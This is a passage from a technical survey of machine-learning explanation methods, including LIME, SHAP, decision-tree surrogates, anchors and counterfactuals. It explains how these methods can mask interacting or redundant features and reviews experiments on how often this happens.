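One X-ray showed a pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Logistic regression adds up log-odds, and a probability above 99 per cent corresponds to log-odds above 4.6. With every segment healthy, the log-odds were −4.9. Restoring the diseased version of segment 9 raised them by 11.7 to 6.8. Restoring only segment 11 also raised the probability above 99 per cent, so either segment alone was enough.

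White and colleagues point out that LIME's weighted sum of probabilities cannot represent this redundancy. If each segment alone raises the probability from near 0 to 0.99, the sum for both would be almost 2. Logistic regression can represent the redundancy without a joint term because its probabilities level off near 1.

The segment scores can still mask the rule, because they are the regression coefficients. Either segment is enough for a positive prediction (OR) when the log-odds are −5 + 10x₁ + 10x₂, but both are necessary (AND) when they are −15 + 10x₁ + 10x₂. The coefficients are the same in both cases, so a reader needs the intercept to tell the rules apart.

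XOR requires an interaction term even in a logistic equation. Without one, the log-odds are b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. They must be positive at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and adding those two values shows that 2b + w₁ + w₂ is positive. They must also be negative at (0, 0) and (1, 1), but those two values add up to the same sum, which can't be both positive and negative.

CLEAR Image did recover a more complicated rule. In a set of artificial images, an image counted as diseased if it contained a square and either a triangle or a thin-lined ellipse. This rule has the same structure as the beetle example, with the square in place of temperature. In a reported example, the equation correctly showed that the square was necessary but not sufficient, and that adding either of the other shapes was enough for the image to count as diseased.

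White and colleagues found overdetermination in 17 per cent of the chest X-rays they tested. In a separate measure, replacing a single segment flipped the classification to healthy in also 17 per cent of cases, while 78 per cent required two to four replacements. Occlusion, which removes one segment at a time, would therefore have found no flip in most of the X-rays. These figures depend on how the method divides the image.

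CLEAR Image also located the relevant regions better than methods such as LIME, by an average of 27 per cent on the X-rays and 31 per cent on the artificial images. A doctor had marked the regions on the X-rays, so the 27 per cent figure partly reflects whether the classifier relied on the regions a doctor would mark. Because CLEAR Image used different segments and replacement values from LIME, the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the logistic equation.

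### Trees as surrogates

A decision tree splits the inputs by one feature at a time, and each branch can have its own splits. The effect of one feature can therefore depend on another without a product term. A two-level tree represents AND, OR and XOR exactly, and a reader can follow a branch to see which combination of features leads to each output.

*LIMEtree* (2020) keeps LIME's on/off samples but fits a regression tree to them. One tree predicts the probabilities of several classes at once. In an example from the published version, *LIMETREE* (2025), a classifier labels a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball as "tennis ball". The tree first splits on whether the ball is visible. The segment with the dog's face affects the choice between golden retriever and Labrador, but only in the branch where the ball is hidden, a condition that a single weight for the face could not express.

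Short trees can mislead too. In this example, the two-level tree gives the two breeds almost equal probabilities when the ball is hidden. But when only the ball is hidden, the classifier gives golden retriever a probability of 97 per cent. The tree probably differs because each leaf averages over many versions of the photograph in which other segments are hidden as well.

A deep enough tree removes this error. With d segments there are 2^d on/off patterns, and a complete tree has a leaf for each one, so it reproduces the classifier's output on all of them. This does not hold for LIME's binned tabular data, where one pattern corresponds to many inputs.

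In experiments on three image and two tabular datasets, LIMEtree matched the black box more closely than LIME did, at two thirds of the complexity. But a tree's complexity here is its depth relative to the number of features. For an image with 12 segments, a tree at two thirds of full depth has eight levels and up to 256 leaves, while LIME has 12 weights.

A pilot study with eight participants suggests that trees are informative but hard to read. The participants answered 25 per cent more questions correctly with LIMEtree than with LIME, even though they rated LIME easy to use and the trees difficult. The sample is very small, and six of the eight had a background in machine learning.

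### The original masking effect

The term "masking effect" comes from decision trees. The usual tree-building algorithm is greedy, choosing at each node the split that most reduces the variation in the output. *Boosted decision trees* (2022) describes the resulting variable masking, in which a variable that is always slightly worse than another may never enter the tree and then appears irrelevant. If the better variable were removed, the masked one could become very important.

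A small example shows how this affects a surrogate. Let the black box be

f = 0.55x₁ + 0.45x₂

where each feature is 0 or 1 equally often and the two agree in 90 per cent of the data. A split on x₁ accounts for 92 per cent of the variation in f, and a split on x₂ accounts for 88 per cent. The greedy algorithm chooses x₁. If the tree may have only one split, or if the remaining 8 per cent is too little to justify another, x₂ disappears from the explanation despite having almost half the weight in the model.

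A nonlinear, non-additive surrogate can therefore mask a correlated feature even when the black box is linear. If x₂ were an exact copy of x₁ in the data, growing the tree further would not add x₂, because the first split would already fit perfectly. Sampling the features independently, as LIME does, would make x₂ appear at the second level, but it requires querying the black box on feature combinations that are rare or absent in the data.

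### Surrogate splits and random forests

Breiman and colleagues proposed a remedy in 1984. For each split in the tree, they find the split on every other variable that best imitates it, called a surrogate split. Louppe (2014), in *Understanding Random Forests*, gives the resulting measure of importance as

Imp(Xⱼ) = Σₜ ΔI(s̃ₜʲ, t)

where s̃ₜʲ is the best surrogate split on Xⱼ at node t, and ΔI is the reduction in variation it would achieve there. In the one-split tree above, x₁ gets 0.207 and x₂ gets 0.198, so the masked feature reappears.

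Surrogate splits can also assign importance to features that the black box never uses. If f = x₁ but x₂ still agrees with x₁ in 90 per cent of the data, x₂ gets 0.16 and x₁ gets 0.25. Like conditional SHAP, the measure shows which features carry similar information, but not which ones the black box uses.

Surrogate splits are less suited to random forests, which average many trees and consider only a random selection of features at each split. *Random Forests, Decision Trees, and Categorical Predictors* (2017) cites the objections that computing them for many trees takes too long and that the features available at a node may not include a reasonable substitute.

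Random forests can also reduce masking if they consider fewer features at each split. Sutera (2019), in *Importance measures derived from random forests*, explains that masking is strongest when every split considers all features, because the slightly better feature is always chosen. With fewer features to choose from, the others are sometimes chosen instead. Choosing the feature for each split completely at random removes this form of masking, but it usually requires more trees and can make predictions worse when many features are irrelevant.

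It also brings back dilution. With random choices, equivalent features share their importance equally, so each member of a large group can look irrelevant, as with the ten copies of one test result. A forest is also no longer a readable surrogate. Users usually see only its importance scores, one number per feature, which again hide how the features combine.

### XOR and the first split

Greedy tree growth can also fail when the inputs are uncorrelated. For XOR with uniform inputs, neither input is informative by itself, so splitting on either one does not reduce the variation in the output. An algorithm that splits only when doing so reduces the variation will return a constant, even though a tree with two levels of splits would reproduce XOR exactly.

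In a finite sample, chance differences can give the algorithm a first split, but that split may be on an irrelevant feature. With two XOR inputs and ten irrelevant features of the same kind, the algorithm has only about a one in six chance of splitting first on an XOR input. A tree grown to full depth avoids the problem but needs a leaf for every pattern.

If the tree does split on x₁ and then x₂, the usual importance measure assigns all the importance to x₂ and none to x₁, because only the second split reduces the variation. Sutera shows that moving one data point slightly can reverse the order of the splits, which also swaps the two features' importance. This probably explains why XGBoost's built-in measure assigned all the importance to one feature in Fryer and colleagues' XOR experiment, although the model needed both.

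## Rules, sufficient sets and counterfactuals

Attributions, pair scores and surrogate equations describe a feature's role with numbers. Other explanations list sets of features without scoring them. Some list the sufficient sets used earlier to define relevance, which guarantee the prediction when their features stay fixed. Others list flipping sets, which are sets of features whose values can be changed to change the prediction while all other features stay fixed. A flipping set is minimal if no smaller set inside it is also a flipping set. A flipping set together with new values that change the prediction is a counterfactual explanation, such as "without the headache, the model would not have predicted flu".

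### The two lists for AND, OR and XOR

For the patient with both symptoms, (1, 1), let 1 stand for sneezing and 2 for headache. The minimal sets are:

| Rule | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal flipping sets |
|---|---|---|
| AND | {1, 2} | {1} and {2} |
| OR | {1} and {2} | {1, 2} |
| XOR | {1, 2} | {1} and {2} |

With a baseline of (0, 0), SHAP gave AND and OR the same attributions, but their explanations are now opposite. Under AND, the prediction requires both symptoms, so removing either one changes it. Under OR, either symptom is enough, and the prediction changes only when both are removed. Both features appear in every row, including XOR, where SHAP with that baseline gave each feature zero.

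However, XOR has the same lists as AND. The two rules make different predictions for this patient, but the prediction does not always distinguish rules with the same lists. A rule that predicts flu when the symptoms match (both present or both absent) has the same lists as AND and also outputs 1 at (1, 1). A reader can tell from the lists that removing either symptom flips the prediction, but not that removing both would flip it back. The weak form of masking can therefore remain even when no feature is missing.

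### How each list determines the other

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that either complete list determines the other. A hitting set of a list contains at least one feature from every set on it. The minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the flipping sets, and vice versa. The result builds on Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faults.

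A set S is sufficient exactly when it hits every flipping set, meaning that it shares at least one feature with each. If S shares no feature with some flipping set, changing the features in that flipping set can change the prediction while S stays fixed, so S is not sufficient. Conversely, if S is not sufficient, some change outside S alters the prediction, and the changed features contain a minimal flipping set that S does not hit.

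The beetle in the earlier example needs a certain temperature and at least one of two mutations to grow long wings. If it has both mutations, the minimal flipping sets are {temperature} and {mutation 1, mutation 2}. A sufficient set must include at least one feature from each flipping set, so the minimal sufficient sets are {temperature, mutation 1} and {temperature, mutation 2}. These sets show that the temperature is necessary and that either mutation is enough alongside it. In general, a feature that flips the prediction by itself belongs to every sufficient set.

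*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) adds that the complete lists of minimal sufficient sets and minimal flipping sets always contain the same features. If feature i belongs to a minimal sufficient set S, the features left after removing i are no longer sufficient, so they share no feature with some minimal flipping set. S does share a feature with that flipping set, and that feature must be i. For the switch function at (1, 1, 1), SHAP gave the switch x₁ a score of zero, but the minimal flipping sets are {x₂} and {x₁, x₃}, which include x₁.

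A feature can influence a model without being relevant to a particular prediction. At (1, 0, 1), the switch function outputs x₂, which is 0, and the minimal flipping sets are {x₁} and {x₂}. Neither set contains x₃, even though setting x₁ to 0 flips the output only because x₃ is 1.

In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) fill this gap with counterfactuals that add a "support" to each flipping set. The support consists of unchanged features that must keep their values for the new prediction to be certain. They first find a minimal flipping set and an altered input with a different prediction. They then find a minimal sufficient set for the new prediction that includes all the changed features, and prove that such a set always exists. Its remaining features are the support.

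In the example, once x₁ changes to 0, the values of x₁ and x₃ guarantee the new output of 1, so the support is {x₃}. The explanation is then "setting x₁ to 0 gives an output of 1 as long as x₃ stays at 1, whatever x₂ is". Supports also distinguish AND from XOR. Under AND, removing the sneezing rules out a flu prediction whether or not the patient has a headache, so the support is empty. Under XOR, removing the sneezing produces a flu prediction only if the headache remains, so the support is {2}, the headache feature.

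### Anchors

Proving that a set is sufficient usually requires access to the whole model. The team behind LIME proposed a weaker guarantee that needs only queries. In the method of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, an explanation is a rule A, a list of conditions that the input x meets. The precision of the rule is

prec(A) = P( f(z) = f(x), given that z meets A )

where z is a random altered version of x. A rule counts as an anchor if its precision is at least 0.95. Since the method only estimates precision from samples, it requires this with high probability. Coverage is the probability that the rule applies to an altered input drawn without regard to the rule. For text, *A Sea of Words* (2022) measures coverage as the share of documents that contain the anchor's words, which was 12 per cent for one example review. Among all the anchors, the aim is to find the one with the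 greatest coverage.

The search starts with an empty rule, which applies to every input. It tries adding each available condition, keeps the candidate with the highest estimated precision, and repeats until the rule qualifies. To save queries, it focuses them on the two leading candidates until one is clearly more precise. It does not maximize coverage directly, but shorter rules tend to cover more inputs. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the default software likewise minimizes rule length.

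An anchor can state a joint condition that a list of weights would hide. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", LIME gives "not" a positive weight, so a reader might wrongly expect the word to count in favour of a film described as "not good". The anchor is "not" and "bad" together. In a model of LendingClub loans, a credit score of at most 649 was enough for the model to predict a bad loan. For one applicant, the anchor for a good loan combined a score between 649 and 699 with a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000. In a user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, people predicted a model's behaviour on new inputs more accurately and with less effort with anchors than with linear explanations.

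### What a single set leaves out

Anchors returns only one rule, which is a problem for OR. If all four combinations of symptoms are equally likely in the samples, the empty rule has a precision of ¾. Adding "x₁ = 1" raises the precision to 1, and the search stops. The rule is correct, but it doesn't mention x₂, which would also have been enough by itself. A doctor who reads "sneezing, therefore flu" might conclude that the model ignores headaches. This is the strong form of masking. SHAP, although additive, does better here because it gives both symptoms ½.

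XOR causes a different difficulty because no single condition raises the precision above ½. A greedy search therefore has no basis for choosing a relevant feature over an irrelevant one, and any irrelevant condition it adds early stays in the rule. Keeping several candidate rules at each step, as the full Anchors algorithm does, reduces this risk.

A single counterfactual has the opposite weakness. It must name both symptoms for OR, but it can leave one out for AND. "Without the sneezing, no flu" is a complete counterfactual for AND, even though the headache matters just as much.

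For these two rules, one anchor and one counterfactual would together include both features, but this does not work in general. For the beetle, the anchor might be {temperature, mutation 1} and the counterfactual {temperature}, so neither would include mutation 2. If there are ten copies of one test result, each enough for the prediction, an anchor includes one copy and leaves out the other nine. To avoid the strong form of masking, an explanation must list all the minimal sets, or enough of them to include every relevant feature.

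### The cost of complete lists

One list can be much longer than the other. Consider the rule

(x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₃ OR x₄) AND … AND (x₁₉ OR x₂₀)

with every feature equal to 1. It has ten minimal flipping sets, one for each pair, but 1,024 minimal sufficient sets, because each one takes one feature from every pair. Since either list determines the other, a reader could use the short one and lose nothing. Swapping AND and OR in the rule swaps the two lengths.

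Ignatiev and colleagues listed every minimal set for models of 50 boosted trees per class, each three levels deep. The table gives averages per prediction.

| Dataset | Predictions | Sufficient sets | Flipping sets | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 4,414 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.1 s |
| Compas (reoffending) | 778 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 0.1 s |
| Spam e-mail | 2,344 | 8.1 | 10.6 | 2.9 s |
| Adult income | 5,579 | 9.4 | 11.9 | 1.4 s |
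| Recidivism | 3,696 | 16.4 | 21.1 | 1.0 s |
| German credit | 1,000 | 59.2 | 66.8 | 16.9 s |

Complete lists are feasible to compute for these models but harder to read, since few people would study 59 sufficient sets to understand one credit decision. The flipping sets are easier to understand because they are smaller, averaging 1.4 to 3.6 features depending on the dataset.

Incomplete lists can still be informative. In another experiment, the same researchers trained boosted trees to distinguish real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. SHAP highlighted pixels at the edges and in the middle of the images but did not show why they mattered. Many of the edge pixels were flipping sets of size one. The generated images often had a few grey pixels at the edge, and the model had learned to use this defect. Many of the highlighted pixels in the middle appeared in flipping sets of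 size two, so they changed the prediction only in pairs.

Computing time rises quickly for larger problems. The 2026 experiments by Ignatiev and colleagues covered 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets with 7 to 60 features. For boosted trees, finding one counterfactual with its support took 2.1 seconds on average and always finished. Finding all the counterfactuals that changed the fewest features did not finish within five minutes in 428 cases. In the cases that finished, the median number of counterfactuals was 19 and the largest was 17,697. These counts treat different new values for the same features as separate counterfactuals, so they overstate how many sets of features a reader would need.

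The difficulty of computing these sets also depends on the type of model. For a single decision tree, *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that all the minimal flipping sets can be found in polynomial time. For each leaf with a different prediction, the features that kept the input from reaching it form a candidate set. The same does not hold for listing the sufficient sets. Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern solvers can do it in practice, often faster than searching for the smallest sufficient set directly.

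These exact methods need a logical description of the model. A user who can only query the model can confirm that a change flips the prediction by trying it once, but can rarely confirm that a set of features is sufficient to guarantee the prediction.

### Counterfactuals and SHAP on the same decisions

In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) make the search easier by allowing each feature only one replacement value, such as its average. They define a counterfactual explanation as a set of features whose replacement changes the decision, when replacing only some of them does not. They distinguish the decision from the score behind it, because a feature can raise the score a lot without affecting whether the score crosses the threshold.

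Three small decision rules show what SHAP can hide even when it explains the decision rather than the score. In each, all three features equal 1 and their replacement values are 0.

| Decision rule | SHAP values | Counterfactual explanations |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ OR x₂ | ½, ½, 0 | {1, 2} |
| x₁ AND x₂ | ½, ½, 0 | {1} and {2} |
| All three on, or only x₁, or only x₂ | ½, ½, 0 | {1}, {2} and {3} |

The third rule shows the strong form of masking. Removing x₃ changes the decision, but its SHAP value is zero because its effects cancel.

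The same confusion arose with real loan data. Fernández-Loría and colleagues trained a logistic regression on part of a dataset of 71,938 LendingClub loans and simulated a lender that refused anyone with a predicted default risk above 23 per cent. SHAP ranked the loan amount first for all four refused applicants they examined. But one of these applicants had six counterfactual explanations and another had fifteen, and only one explanation, the loan amount alone, applied to both.

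For the applicant with fifteen, they then allowed only the loan amount and income to change. Changing either one would have reversed the refusal. When they lowered the lender's threshold by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant would have needed to change both. SHAP gave each feature ½ in both cases. The regression contained no interaction terms, so it was the threshold that made one feature's effect depend on the other. Interactions can therefore matter for decisions even when the model is close to additive.

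The choice of replacement values mattered as much here as the removal rule does for SHAP. The applicant with six explanations had asked for $16,122 more than the average loan, which was enough to explain the refusal. When the replacement values were predicted from approved applicants with similar characteristics, the requested amount was only $123 above the prediction. The only remaining explanation was an income $32,568 below the predicted income.

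A second case study used the Facebook Likes of 587,745 people, with 10,822 pages as features, to choose whom to target with an advertisement for people over 50. For a 34-year-old with 64 Likes, five runs of Kernel SHAP had only one of their top three pages in common. The top three became consistent with eight times as many samples. The counterfactual search took a tenth of a second and found, for example, that the system would not have chosen this person if either the Like for Paul McCartney or the one for Elvis Presley were removed.

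This example was favourable to counterfactuals. The predicted probability was 42 per cent and the threshold was 41.1 per cent, so removing almost any influential page would have brought the probability below the threshold. Finding one counterfactual for each of the 500 people took about 15 seconds. The SHAP experiment took about an hour, but it ran SHAP five times per person, so the difference per explanation was smaller than the total times suggest.

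The third study examined a system that chose which households a charity should mail by multiplying each household's predicted chance of donating by the predicted amount. For one household, the average size of past gifts had a negative SHAP value in the amount model, but appeared in all six counterfactual explanations of the decision to send a letter. This is weaker evidence of masking because the SHAP value described only the amount model, while the counterfactuals described the combined decision. The studies show that masking occurs in realistic systems, but a few chosen cases are not enough to estimate how often.

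### Three meanings of "sufficient"

Under the strict definition, a set is disqualified if even one combination of the other features, however unrealistic, changes the prediction, so strict sets can be large. In the 2026 experiments by Ignatiev and colleagues, the datasets had 27 features on average. The sufficient sets averaged 9 features for the boosted trees and about 20 for neural networks with only 24 hidden units. The minimal flipping sets averaged about two features for both types of model.

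One response is to relax the requirement. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of sufficient set. A robust set must preserve the prediction for all values of the other features within some range. A probabilistic set, such as an anchor, must preserve it with high probability when the other features are random. A baseline set must preserve it when the other features take fixed reference values.

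The looser versions can bring back masking. Suppose an AND model predicts flu and 96 per cent of the random samples include a headache. Then "sneezing" alone has a precision of 0.96, which passes the threshold for an anchor, so the rule omits the headache even though removing it would change the prediction. The baseline version fails on XOR. At (1, 1), replacing both symptoms with 0 leaves the output at 0, so the empty set counts as sufficient and the explanation omits both features.

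When features are correlated, we must choose, as with SHAP, whether to include inputs that never occur in the data. Suppose x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ in the data and the model is f = x₁. A strict explanation contains only x₁, but it relies on inputs where the two features differ, which never occur. If we include only inputs where they agree, {x₂} is also sufficient, although the model never uses x₂. Under this restriction, AND and OR also have identical lists of sufficient sets, because they differ only when x₁ ≠ x₂.

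Whether a set of features is sufficient depends on how the other features can change. On images of handwritten digits, Bassan and colleagues found that 98 per cent of the sets from Anchors preserved the prediction when the other pixels changed slightly, 91 per cent when they took random values, and only 16 per cent when they were black. *Explainability is Not a Game* also warns that an anchor may not be a logically valid rule, whereas a strict sufficient set always gives one.

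### Networks trained to give short sufficient sets

The smallest set is still hard to find under looser definitions. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding it for a neural network is NP-complete in the baseline version and at least as hard in the other two. Even getting within a reasonable factor of the smallest size is intractable in the worst case.

Their alternative is to train a network that outputs a sufficient set along with its prediction. The network gives each feature a value between 0 and 1, and the features above a threshold form the set. During training, a second pass keeps those features and replaces the others. The training minimizes

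L = L_pred + λ · L_faith + ξ · L_card

where the first term penalizes wrong predictions, the second penalizes a change of prediction on the second pass, and the third penalizes large sets. The constants λ and ξ control the balance. The way the second pass replaces features determines which version of sufficiency the network learns.

The table compares these networks with Anchors applied to ordinary networks. "Size" is the share of the input in the set, and "sufficient" is the share of sets that passed the test. The image tests used the robust version, and the text tests used the probabilistic one.

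| Task | Trained sets: size, sufficient | Anchors: size, sufficient | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.4%, 99% | 9.0%, 98% | +0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 13%, 90% | 21%, 86% | −1.96 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 0.5%, 81% | 20%, 89% | −4.7 |
| Film reviews | 50%, 96% | 1.1%, 89% | −0.87 |
| Sentence pairs | 54%, 95% | 10%, 35% | −0.61 |

The trained networks produced explanations in a thousandth of a second or less, while Anchors took about two minutes per image on ImageNet. The trained sets were tiny but less reliable on ImageNet photographs. On text they were reliable but contained about half the words, which is too many for a concise explanation.

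The sufficient sets for images are small partly because the test was easy, as each pixel outside the set could change by only 0.12. When the test set those pixels to black, the sufficient set for a network trained for that test was 24 per cent of a digit image, compared with 1.4 per cent before.

This approach replaces the black box, so it cannot explain a model already in use. It also outputs only one set per prediction. If either of two features is enough on its own, the size penalty favors selecting only one, just as Anchors selects only one for an OR function.

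### Too many explanations, and what an applicant can change

Listing every set avoids these omissions, but critics object that people prefer simple explanations to a long list of competing ones. Fernández-Loría and colleagues reply that the sets can be ranked by how useful they are to the reader. In the Facebook study, they penalised unfamiliar pages, so the search first found explanations with popular pages such as "Pink Floyd". Their search can also favour features that a person can change. Ranking makes the list more useful, but showing only the top entry brings back the masking. For a patient warned about heart disease, a ranking that excludes sex because patients cannot change it would hide that the model uses it.

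A ranking also gives power to whoever designs it. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that a lender can choose which explanations to disclose and may do so in its own interest. US credit notices usually give no more than four reasons for a refusal, too few to cover the fifteen explanations for the loan applicant above. Lenders also have an incentive not to disclose more, because enough counterfactuals would reveal the model.

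Barocas and colleagues also question whether people can make the suggested changes. Suppose a lender considers income and length of employment, and tells an applicant to earn $5,000 more. Taking a better-paid job would raise the applicant's income but reset the length of employment, so the lender might refuse again. Waiting for a raise would increase both, so a smaller raise might be enough. Methods that look for the "closest" counterfactual also have to compare changes on different scales, such as dollars and months, and the training data alone is not enough to determine how hard each change is for a particular person.

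These objections apply mainly to explanations used as advice. Someone who wants to know how the model responds to its inputs can treat the features as independent settings, even if a person could not change them separately. For advice, the support of a counterfactual helps with part of the problem by identifying what must stay the same. In this example, the applicant could learn from it that the higher income will secure the loan only if the length of employment does not fall, but not which jobs would meet that condition.

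## What experiments show about how often masking occurs and what reduces it

Examples and proofs show that masking can happen, but not how often it does in trained models. Counting cases requires knowing what score a feature should have received. Some experiments use data built from a known rule, some rebuild the model's predictions from the explanation, and some count the interactions that a richer explanation finds. Their percentages measure different things, and none directly measures how many important features LIME or SHAP scored near zero.

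### Interacting and redundant features in synthetic data

Raskutti and colleagues tested eleven methods on ten synthetic datasets, D1 to D10. Each dataset has 18 features, six that follow a designed pattern and twelve that are noise. In D3, the target depends on products of two independent features. In D4, it depends on XOR-like pairs. Neither feature of a pair shifts the average target by itself. D5 and D8 test redundancy using highly correlated pairs of features. The target uses only one feature of each pair in D5 and both equally in D8.

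The tests measured importance over a whole dataset, so a method that fails them fails to detect the feature across all the data, not just in one prediction. They did not include LIME or ordinary SHAP. The table shows the results for interacting and redundant pairs with 500 data points. LOCO (leave one covariate out) refits a model without the feature and measures the loss of accuracy. GCM (generalized covariance measure) predicts the feature and the target from all the other features, then checks whether the two prediction errors are correlated.

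| Method | Interacting pairs (D3, D4) | Redundant pairs (D8) |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | Misses them | Credits one feature of each pair |
| LOCO | Misses them | Gives little credit to either feature |
| GCM | Misses them | Gives little credit to either feature |
| Importance from a decision tree | Misses them | Credits both |
| Permutation importance, integrated gradients | Find them | Credit both |

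Lasso fails because it fits a linear model, which cannot represent a product. LOCO could in principle detect an interaction, because a model without one of the two features predicts worse, but its fitted models did not learn the interactions well enough. On D8, LOCO and occlusion both fail because removing one of two near-copies has almost no effect.

MinSHAP, a variant of the Shapley value, failed on both kinds of data. It measures how much a feature improves predictions when added to each set of other features, and reports the smallest improvement instead of the average. In D3 and D4, a feature adds nothing when its partner is absent, so the smallest improvement is zero. In D5, a feature adds almost nothing when its near-copy is present. MinSHAP therefore scored every feature zero in all three datasets.

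SAGE, which averages the same improvements as an ordinary Shapley value, had a different problem. In D7, features form chains in which each one influences the next and only the last affects the target directly. SAGE gave considerable credit to the earlier features because they are correlated with the last one and can stand in for it when it is absent. Conditional SHAP similarly gives credit to features the model does not use.

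Methods that work directly on a given function, such as integrated gradients and permutation importance, had an advantage in the comparison because they were applied to the true function, while LOCO and MinSHAP depended on models fitted to 70 per cent of the data. Success was measured by the share of total importance that fell on irrelevant features, so a method could succeed even when its scores for relevant features were near zero. The variance of a partial dependence curve did well on D3 by this measure, although the curve for a product of independent features that average zero should be flat. With 500 points, chance gives the curve a standard deviation of roughly 0.13, compared with 5.2 for the output. This still counts as a success because the noise features score exactly zero.

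Redundancy also had a large effect on real data. Raskutti and colleagues trained a random forest on 300 molecular measurements from 461 tumour samples to distinguish ductal from lobular tumours, then applied twelve feature-importance methods. MinSHAP scored all 300 features zero. The median feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match, so almost any measurement had a substitute. Correlation, LOCO and GCM spread importance over many features, while integrated gradients and Lasso concentrated it on a few. Nobody knows the correct scores for these data, so the disagreement does not show which method is right.

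### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

An explanation that describes a model well should contain enough information to reproduce its predictions. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) use this as a test in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. For SHAP, they plot each feature's scores against its values, average the scores within 20 bins and join the averages into a curve. For LIME, they do the same after multiplying each local slope by the feature's distance from its mean. To predict a new case, they read one value from each curve and add the values. They adjust only the overall level, so a flexible second model cannot make up for a poor explanation.

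The test covered 13 real datasets and four families of models: random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. It also included partial dependence and accumulated local effects (ALE), which builds a curve by adding up the average change in output over small steps of a feature. The first two columns show the share of variation in the black box's predictions that the rebuilt predictor reproduces, before and after rescaling the curves. The last column shows the AUC on the true labels, which is the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one.

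| Predictor | Match to black box | Match after rescaling | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black boxes (average) | – | – | 0.917 |
| Additive spline model fitted to the labels | – | – | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Linear model fitted to the labels | – | – | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 | 0.870 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | 0.845 |

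LIME gains most from rescaling because its ridge regression shrinks the slopes. Its scores contain much of the information but are too small, so a feature can look unimportant even when there are no interactions or correlations between features.

Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap of 0.022 in AUC between the SHAP predictor and the black boxes to interactions that no additive explanation can convey. They take the gap's small size as support for using a black box together with explanations. But the same figures also support using the additive spline model instead, since its AUC is within 0.017 of the black boxes' and it has no interactions for an explanation to hide.

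The small gap in AUC is weak evidence that the black boxes contain few interactions, because AUC depends only on how a model ranks cases and can stay high when the predictions change. Even after rescaling, the SHAP predictor leaves about 18 per cent of the variation in the black boxes' outputs unexplained. Some of that may come from explaining probabilities instead of log-odds, since a model that adds up log-odds is no longer additive once it converts them to probabilities.

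Correlation can also make an interaction look additive. Take the pure interaction f = x₁x₂, where both features are standard normal. If the features are independent, averaging each one's marginal SHAP values at each of its values gives a flat curve, and the predictor rebuilt from these curves reproduces none of the variation in f. If their correlation is 0.9, the curves are 0.45(x₁² − 1) and 0.45(x₂² − 1). Their sum reproduces 98 per cent of the variation, because x₁² and x₂² are both close to x₁x₂ when the features are nearly equal.

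Partial dependence curves for this model stay flat at either correlation, which may help explain why SHAP did better than partial dependence on real data. SHAP was ahead on 12 of 13 real datasets, and its average lead was 0.096. On five synthetic designs with independent features, SHAP was slightly behind every time, by 0.005 on average. Selbæk and Hammer prove that partial dependence curves add up to the best possible additive approximation when features are independent, so SHAP could have beaten them on these designs only by chance.

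In their synthetic data with independent features, rescaling the partial dependence curves changed the match by at most 0.4 per cent for three of the four model families, even when interactions made up three quarters of the signal. When the features had a correlation of 0.85, rescaling improved the match by 59 per cent for neural networks and 38 per cent for support vector machines, but only 7 per cent for boosted trees and 4 per cent for random forests. A large gain from rescaling is therefore a sign of correlation rather than interaction, although a small gain does not rule out correlation.

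Selbæk and Hammer left out one real dataset because one model's partial dependence curves failed so badly on it that they dominated the averages. They acknowledge that this removed a clear case of the failure their theory predicts, so the averages probably understate the harm correlation can do.

A more basic limitation for studying masking is that the test averages SHAP values into one curve per feature, which discards the variation that interactions cause. For XOR with a uniform background, the curves are flat and the predictor rebuilt from them returns a constant, even though the original SHAP values are not zero. An explanation also cannot score higher on the test by including joint terms.

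Selbæk and Hammer tested measures of explanation quality by adding noise to explanations and checking how often each measure rated the original as better. Their own measure did so 97 per cent of the time, and faithfulness correlation, an established measure, 98 per cent. A measure of sparseness, which gives better scores to explanations that concentrate on a few features, did so only 35 per cent of the time. Sparseness is an especially poor target where masking is a concern, because hiding an important feature can improve the sparseness score.

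### Counting interactions in explanations of real data

In an earlier study, *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2020) tried to estimate how often additive explanations are unreliable in practice. They began with a random forest that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. For a two-year-old boy in second class, it gave a survival probability of 96 per cent. They explained this prediction with Break Down, which adds features in a single order and reports how each one changes the average prediction. SHAP averages these changes over all orders.

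Both orders in the example start with sex, which lowers the survival probability by 19 percentage points. If class comes next, it lowers the probability by another 7 points and age then raises it by 81. If age comes before class, age adds 27 points and class adds 48. Class lowers the boy's probability when it comes before age because the average prediction for second-class passengers reflects mostly adults. Once age is included, class raises it sharply because a child in second class was much more likely to survive than one in third.

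SHAP and LIME also disagreed about this passenger:

| Method | Age | Sex | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.24 |
| LIME | −0.16 | 0.41 | −0.03 |

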